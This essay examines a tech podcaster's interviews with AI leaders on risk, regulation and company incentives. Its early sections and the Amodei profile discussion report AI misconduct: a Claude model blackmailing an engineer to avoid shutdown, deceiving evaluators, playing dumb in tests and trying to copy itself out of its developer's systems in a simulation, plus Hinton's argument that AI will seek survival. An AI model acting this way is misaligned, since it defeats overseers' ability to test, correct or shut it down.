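Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on the episode, explains why Hinton thinks such design is necessary. He argues that an AI system with almost any goal will work out that it can't achieve the goal if it ceases to exist, so it will try to survive, by blackmail if necessary. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude 4 described a model that repeatedly tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This happened in a simulation that left the model few other options, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but is little evidence of how common it would be.

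Mind Revolution doubts that caring would be enough, because the system would arrive at self-preservation by its own reasoning, while caring is only a preference that developers add in training. It argues that self-preservation would therefore override caring. But on Hinton's account, the system would try to survive only as a means to its goals. If its main goal really were people's welfare, it would have a reason to accept being switched off whenever that was better for them. The harder problem is checking that training has produced that goal rather than something that looks like it.

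Hinton did not trust companies to solve this. He said they have a legal duty to maximise profits but none to avoid wiping out human beings, and that Anthropic was "caught in a bind" because it had to raise money to compete. He overstated the law, since American directors have wide discretion and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Companies are still under commercial pressure, because those that fall behind lose customers and investors. Hinton compared regulation to a steering wheel and said the big companies were asking to build "this very fast car without a steering wheel".

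Fortune reports that he has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity after superintelligence arrives. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and there is no record of similar events to test it against.

### What Hassabis and Suleyman proposed

The laboratory heads share some of these concerns. Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that developers should test for deception early. If a system can deceive its testers, every other safety test becomes unreliable, since the system may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. He wanted developers and government safety institutes to track deception as closely as they track intelligence, and to try out systems in secure, isolated environments.

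By that summer, Anthropic had already reported that Claude tried to deceive evaluators when it thought they might rewrite its values, as Kantrowitz wrote in his 2025 profile of Dario Amodei for Big Technology. In 2026, Hinton told Kantrowitz that chatbots sometimes play dumb during tests (Big Technology, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). He took this as a sign that they are conscious, which does not follow, but Hassabis's worry doesn't depend on consciousness. Testing a deceptive system in a closed-off environment limits the damage it can do during the test but can't show how it will behave outside that environment.

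In a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman proposed building "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always works in people's service, concentrates on particular problems such as medical diagnosis, and has restricted autonomy. He admitted that nobody had given him a reassuring account of how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. Restricting autonomy would meet part of Aguirre's objection and resembles Bengio's proposal. But customers will pay for agents that do whole jobs unsupervised, and if Microsoft refused to build them, a competitor could. Suleyman was also describing how his own company meant to behave, and Saunders and Hinton thought promises of that kind inadequate.

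### Amodei's dispute with Huang

Amodei gave the fullest reply, in the July 2025 interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He was angry that people called him a doomer. His father died in 2006 after a long illness, and within three or four years the cure rate for that illness rose from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. Amodei said this was why he understood the harm delay can do, and that he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". He thought investing early in safety would let development continue.

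Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, gave a less generous explanation after Amodei called for controls on selling advanced chips to China. Huang claimed that Amodei thought AI was "so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Nvidia then accused Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit an established company and keep out its competitors. Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China and had just won a partial relaxation of the controls, while Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that need those chips.

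Amodei said that he wanted a "race to the top". He argued that if companies compete only on speed, everyone loses no matter which company wins. Anthropic therefore adopts a safety practice, publishes it and encourages others to copy it. His main example was its responsible scaling policy, which sets conditions for training and releasing models according to their risks. He said that once Anthropic had published one, people at other companies could use it to persuade their own managers.

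This is a fair answer to Huang, since a company that wanted a monopoly would be unlikely to give away its safety methods. But Amodei also said that it doesn't matter who wins a race to the top, which is hard to reconcile with his reasons for leaving OpenAI. He told Kantrowitz that anyone who works for a leader with insincere motives is "just contributing to something bad", so he evidently thinks it matters a great deal who is in charge. His example is also weaker now, because Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, organised that statement.

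### From warning to a slowdown

In 2025, Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that AI was impossible to control, and that Anthropic had got better at controlling its models with each release. But if models advanced by a few years while safety techniques stayed as they were, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". He doubted that slowing down would be easy, because one company's restraint would not stop its competitors or China.

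That November Amodei told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Fortune, 2025). Saunders had said something similar after leaving OpenAI. By August 2026 Amodei was defending regulation in a long post on X (Fortune, 2026), and in September he called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should require frontier laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their premises. It would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

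The waiting period addresses the danger of losing control of a system that improves itself. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic to work on alignment, had already warned of this in Kantrowitz's 2025 profile. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a real but fairly short delay. If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would lengthen that cycle by between a third and a half, or by less if the company used the time for tests it would have run anyway.

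Amodei's change of position fits the condition he gave in 2025 better than it fits his slogan. He had hoped that warnings would make a slowdown unnecessary, but 14 months later he was asking for one. Either the models had advanced faster than he expected or safety work had gone more slowly. His remedy changed most, because the race to the top relied on companies copying good examples, while the November plan would compel them. At least within the United States, the plan would also address his objection that one company can't slow down alone. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Nvidia had made the same charge the year before. The fairest test of that charge would be whether the final rules cost Anthropic as much as its competitors, and whether a new company could afford to comply.

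### Evidence that would settle the argument

The people in this dispute disagree first over whether companies can police themselves. The best evidence that they can would be a laboratory holding back a profitable model for months while competitors gained on it and no law required the delay. Employees keeping their jobs after objecting to a release would also be evidence. Saunders's testimony, Anthropic's retreat in February and Amodei's request for legislation all count against self-policing. Amodei's request is especially strong evidence because he runs one of the companies and had trusted more than most in companies setting a voluntary example.

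They also differ over whether control improves as fast as capability. Amodei could have been right that Anthropic controlled each model better than the last, even if control was falling behind capability. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but customers give it ten times as many tasks, incidents rise fivefold. The tasks may also be more dangerous, as when a model moves from drafting emails to running a laboratory. A useful measure would therefore include how often models cause serious harm in real use as well as how they score in tests. Given Hassabis's point about deception, the test scores are hard to trust unless researchers can also examine a model's internal workings to see why it behaved well.

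Most of this evidence is inside the companies. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could collect it, and if someone other than the companies paid them, they could report their findings without risking $2 million of their own shares.

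## How Kantrowitz questions his guests and how the interviews were received

Kantrowitz had firm opinions about AI risk before he interviewed most of the people who worry about it. He set them out in a November 2023 newsletter column, also published by TheWrap as *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. He allowed that people who expect AI to wipe out humanity might be sincere, but he thought their worries "feel pretty thin" and that companies with something to gain had helped to publicise them. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement putting extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war and pandemics. He argued that such alarm pushes politicians towards strict rules, which big companies have compliance departments to handle, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. He thought this advantage was "probably why you're hearing so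 much about AI destroying the world".

This is a reasonable argument about regulation, and Nvidia and David Sacks later made much the same case against Dario Amodei. It is a poor argument about extinction, because a company can profit from a true warning. The column's technical evidence also has not held up. Kantrowitz cited a new paper suggesting that large language models could do little beyond their training, and quoted the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan, who said that if so, "the gravy train will run out soon". Three years later, AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics. The only doomer Kantrowitz quoted was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he misnamed.

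By July 2025 he was less sure. In Big Technology's profile of Amodei, he raised the possibility that progress stops and causes "a historic investor wipeout", which he said believers in AI don't like to discuss. But he also asked Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. Kaplan said it could be two or three years away, or much longer. Kantrowitz still suspected the motive, commenting that some of this talk clearly helped Anthropic sell its services, but he no longer treated that as a reason to dismiss the idea. He said models now wrote code well enough that it "no longer feels completely insane".

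He went further in February 2026, after thousands of AI agents, programs that act online for their owners, gathered on a social network called Moltbook. In *MoltBook Is A Warning*, Kantrowitz (2026) wrote that "humanity simply isn't ready for autonomous AI bots" and that people might not be able to restrain a more serious version. He wrote the piece in partnership with the *Boston Globe*'s Ideas section.

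Moltbook is weak evidence for that fear. Kantrowitz acknowledged that people had written some of the posts, and he described the network in his subtitle as mostly roleplay. His better evidence was how people behaved. The founder had used an AI to write the site's code, which exposed sensitive access credentials, and thousands of people had connected their bots despite the risks. Kantrowitz also quoted CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, who warned that unchecked agents can spread mistakes faster than anyone can intervene. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity, so it benefits from that warning. Kantrowitz didn't mention this, though he probably would have in 2023.

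His view has therefore changed but not reversed. In the 2026 column he was giving the warning himself, but it was about badly secured agents that people might lose control of, whereas the 2023 column was about extinction. Someone could consistently dismiss the danger of extinction and still fear losing control of such agents.

His position since then is less clear. The headlines in Big Technology's *Sitemap* (2026) for the following three months include "Are AI's Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?" and "The AI Data Center Backlash is Now Impossible to Ignore", which are mostly about business and politics. In June the Friday show was still discussing whether Anthropic's talk of self-improving AI was marketing. None of the headlines gives his own predicted date for AGI.

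### Borrowed objections

The newsletter promoted one episode that February as "a cool-headed, deeply practical look at what's next for AI". Cool-headed interviews can easily become too polite, and Kantrowitz usually avoids this by raising someone else's objection. He read Amodei a complaint from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models can't keep learning after training. He told Demis Hassabis that Sam Altman wanted everyone to agree that AGI had already "whooshed by". This lets guests attack an objection without attacking the host, and it makes people who might never debate each other answer the same point.

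Both questions worked, drawing out Amodei's ten million biologists and Hassabis's own test for AGI. Kantrowitz challenged Hassabis's reply but not Amodei's. He could have asked Amodei how a model that forgets each day's work would keep an ordinary job, which is closer to Patel's complaint than a biology breakthrough. Instead he moved on, asking whether Amodei's faith in scale made him overlook new techniques.

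Sometimes the objection is his own. In the interview with Hassabis that Kantrowitz recorded at Davos in January 2026, he set out a theory of how the AI business could collapse:

1. Training ever larger models brings only limited gains.
2. Small models, such as Google's Gemini Flash, become as cheap to run as a web search.
3. The industry no longer needs the huge data centres it has promised to pay for, and the losses spread.

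Hassabis called this plausible but unlikely. He said that AI had already proved its worth in science, that parts of the industry were probably in a bubble, and that Google would do well either way. As an example of the bubble, he cited start-ups raising tens of billions of dollars with no product or research. He answered candidly but didn't address the theory's third step, which is the weak one. If the cost of a query falls to a tenth and people make 20 times as many queries, total spending on computing doubles. The theory holds only if demand grows more slowly than costs fall, and neither man discussed whether it would.

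Kantrowitz was more persistent about advertising. He repeated a joke from social media that companies planning to rely on ad revenue must be nowhere near AGI. Hassabis thought this was a reasonable point about his competitors and said that Google had no plans at the moment for ads in its Gemini app. Kantrowitz brought up remarks by Google's chief executive, then a report that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini that year. "We have no current plans. That's all I can say," Hassabis replied. He revealed nothing new, but by adding "That's all I can say" he gave listeners reason not to read much into the denial.

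### What follow-up questions could get from Amodei

In several exchanges in The Singju Post's transcript of the Amodei interview, Kantrowitz pressed Amodei for information and got little. In one, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic didn't talk publicly about why its model Claude was so good at writing code, and Kantrowitz asked him why it was. Amodei repeated that they didn't talk about it, and Kantrowitz said, "I have to ask."

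Kantrowitz had prepared more thoroughly on costs. One developer had told him about getting $6,000 worth of use from a $200 monthly subscription. Start-ups complained that Claude was often unavailable, and the head of the coding company Replit said prices had stopped falling. Kantrowitz asked whether the models had become too expensive for Anthropic to run. Amodei answered that the question contained assumptions, some of them wrong. When Kantrowitz asked which, Amodei instead predicted that the price of a given level of ability would fall, while the price of the best models would stay about the same. Anthropic is a private company, and Kantrowitz admitted a little later that he was "just guessing" about its accounts and hoped to get the truth from Amodei.

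Kantrowitz next asked when Anthropic would make a profit, and Amodei gave a fuller answer. He described a hypothetical company that loses more each year even though every model it has put on sale makes money. The company spends $100 million on training a model in 2023. That model earns $200 million in 2024, but the company spends $1 billion on the next one that year, so it loses $800 million. In 2025 the second model earns $2 billion while the company spends $10 billion on a third, and the loss grows to $8 billion.

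Amodei said these were not Anthropic's figures. The example shows how a company can have a sound business despite heavy losses, but only because it assumes that each model earns twice what it cost. If the $1 billion model brought in $800 million, both the model and the company would lose money. The obvious next question was how much Anthropic's real models earned per dollar spent on training. Kantrowitz moved on to open-source competition without asking it, though Amodei might well have refused to answer.

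Kantrowitz's most useful interruption came near the end of his interview with Amodei. He had asked whether Amodei's wish to make a difference led him to discount the chance that nobody could control the technology. Amodei talked at some length about the powerful people who attacked him for giving warnings. "Right, but you're still assuming that we can control it," Kantrowitz said. Amodei continued on that subject for a while, but then said he saw no evidence that control was impossible and described the circumstances in which he would call for a slowdown. People could later compare his 2026 proposals with those circumstances.

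Kantrowitz didn't challenge that answer on air. He thanked Amodei for how much research Anthropic publishes and said the world was better off for it. In the written profile, he put Amodei's reassurance shortly after some of the evidence against it, including the blackmail attempts and a Claude model's attempt, in a simulation, to copy itself out of Anthropic's systems. This gave readers evidence for weighing the claim that people who listened only to the closing minutes didn't have.

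### The reporting behind the Amodei profile

Kantrowitz based the profile on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. He used the podcast recording partly to check what they had told him. He had heard that Amodei called his allies at OpenAI "the pandas". Amodei said he had never used the name, though other people might have, so Kantrowitz wrote in the profile that "some" called them that. An acquaintance had said that Amodei refused to watch *Game of Thrones* because it had no impact on the world. Amodei said he had avoided it because it was so negative.

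The wider reporting turned up things Amodei was unlikely to volunteer. Michael Berry, his doctoral supervisor at Princeton, called Amodei his most talented graduate student ever, but also "kind of a proud person" who was used to applause. Former colleagues at OpenAI told Kantrowitz that Amodei could be abrasive and that some saw his long memos on values as heavy-handed. Kantrowitz also brought up an internal message, obtained by *Wired*, about raising money from Gulf states. In it, Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

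Nvidia and OpenAI both replied, OpenAI more pointedly. Its spokesperson said that the company's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". Amodei had left OpenAI partly because he couldn't control such decisions. The profile gives OpenAI's reply some support, since Anthropic had by then taken $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. These investments suggest that building large models pushes companies into similar deals whoever runs them, but they don't settle Amodei's main complaint, which was that OpenAI's leaders were insincere.

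The named sources are less balanced. Apart from Amodei, Kantrowitz quotes 13 people by name from his own interviews. Four worked at Anthropic, two had invested in it and three were customers. The other four were Berry, two of Amodei's former colleagues, from Princeton and the Chinese search company Baidu, and a former girlfriend of his. The criticism from inside OpenAI is anonymous, and OpenAI and Nvidia commented only through spokespeople. People who still work in a small industry have good reasons to withhold their names, but readers learn less about who Amodei's critics are than about who his admirers are.

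Kantrowitz also organised the piece around the death of Amodei's father. The story is moving and makes it easier to believe that Amodei wants AI to succeed, but it has no bearing on whether his forecasts are right or whether Anthropic can control its models.

### What other outlets took from the interviews

Other outlets mostly repeated striking phrases or personal stories from the interviews. Futurism, Windows Central and Benzinga all reported William Saunders's comparison of OpenAI to the Titanic. In its headline, Futurism promised the "upsetting truth" that had made him quit, without mentioning Lawrence Lessig or the right to warn. Business Insider did question the comparison. Readers who remember only the comparison will know that a former employee was alarmed, but not what he wanted companies to change.

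Press coverage also slightly changed Altman's proposal to treat AGI as already past. Windows Central's headline presented it as a claim that AGI might already have "whooshed by", which sounds more like a finding about the technology.

Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, wrote up the Amodei interview for Fortune two days after its release. He credited the podcast and got statements from Anthropic and Nvidia. Anthropic told Fortune that Amodei had argued for a national transparency standard that would also bind Anthropic, which addresses the charge that he wanted to shut out competitors.

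The article also contains several errors. It says Amodei predicted that AI would wipe out half of all white-collar jobs, but he warned only about half of entry-level ones. If, for example, a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level, Fortune's figure is five times too large.

Lichtenberg's article also gets two quotations wrong. On the podcast, Amodei said that some of the people cheering for faster AI lacked "a humanistic sense of the benefit of the technology". Lichtenberg presents nearly the same words as Amodei's description of what his father's death had given him. The article also puts the charge that Amodei wants to control the entire industry in quotation marks and attributes it to figures like Huang, but the words were Kantrowitz's paraphrase of Huang's complaint.

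According to a note at the end, Fortune used generative AI to help with the first draft and an editor verified the facts. The note doesn't show whether the software or a person introduced the mistakes, but comparing the draft with the recording would have revealed them.

### Independence and access

Access journalism depends on powerful people continuing to agree to interviews, and critics usually complain that this leads reporters to go easy on them. The *Columbia Journalism Review* has criticised insider AI podcasts, but published criticism of Big Technology by name is scarce. Praise is easier to find, though Big Technology chose it for its own subscription page, which quotes Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, on Kantrowitz's "genuine curiosity" and the podcast's "eclectic mix of newsmakers and journalists".

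Kantrowitz owns his company, so no AI laboratory can order him to drop a subject. That independence matters more since OpenAI's 2026 purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show that also interviews the industry's leaders. Kantrowitz does sell advertising, and the newsletter invites companies to promote their "thought leadership" as well as their products. His column on Moltbook, a site whose founder had let an AI write the code, ran above an advertisement for a tool that builds websites in hours without any coding. The advertiser had not softened the column.

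The AI Summit in June 2026 created a more direct conflict of interest. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was the headliner, two months after his two podcast interviews. Kantrowitz relies on guests like Brockman to attract podcast listeners, but for the summit he was also using Brockman's name to sell tickets. A hostile interview, or a damaging article the week before, could have led Brockman to pull out after the tickets had been sold.

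This does not appear to have kept OpenAI's troubles out of the newsletter. In early February 2026 it ran "New Data: OpenAI's Lead Is Contracting as AI Competition Intensifies", and Brockman still came on the podcast in April. Between those dates, Kantrowitz's site used an internal company message to report on damage to Amazon's data centres, a story that didn't need an executive's cooperation. But a company can tolerate an article about market share. A better test of his independence would be publishing a story that OpenAI had misled the public about safety, then inviting Brockman back.

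The main strength of these interviews is that they put powerful people on the record at length. Kantrowitz could interrupt Amodei to tell him that he was still assuming control was possible, which he couldn't have done with a spokesperson's statement. The recordings and transcripts also date each claim, so anyone can compare it with what the speaker says a year later or what Fortune publishes two days later.

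The main drawback is the questions a host doesn't ask, which are harder to notice. Kantrowitz may have skipped the question of Anthropic's real return on training out of tact, for lack of time, or because he didn't think of it, and readers can't tell which from the transcript. Guests also have a say in when they appear, and Brockman's second interview in April was about GPT-5.5, a new OpenAI model. Kantrowitz can correct for some of this afterwards, as he did in December 2025 when he followed his Altman interview with a column giving his own view of OpenAI's strategy. The Amodei profile was more thorough, but two dozen interviews are a lot of work for one guest when the podcast needs another guest the following Wednesday.
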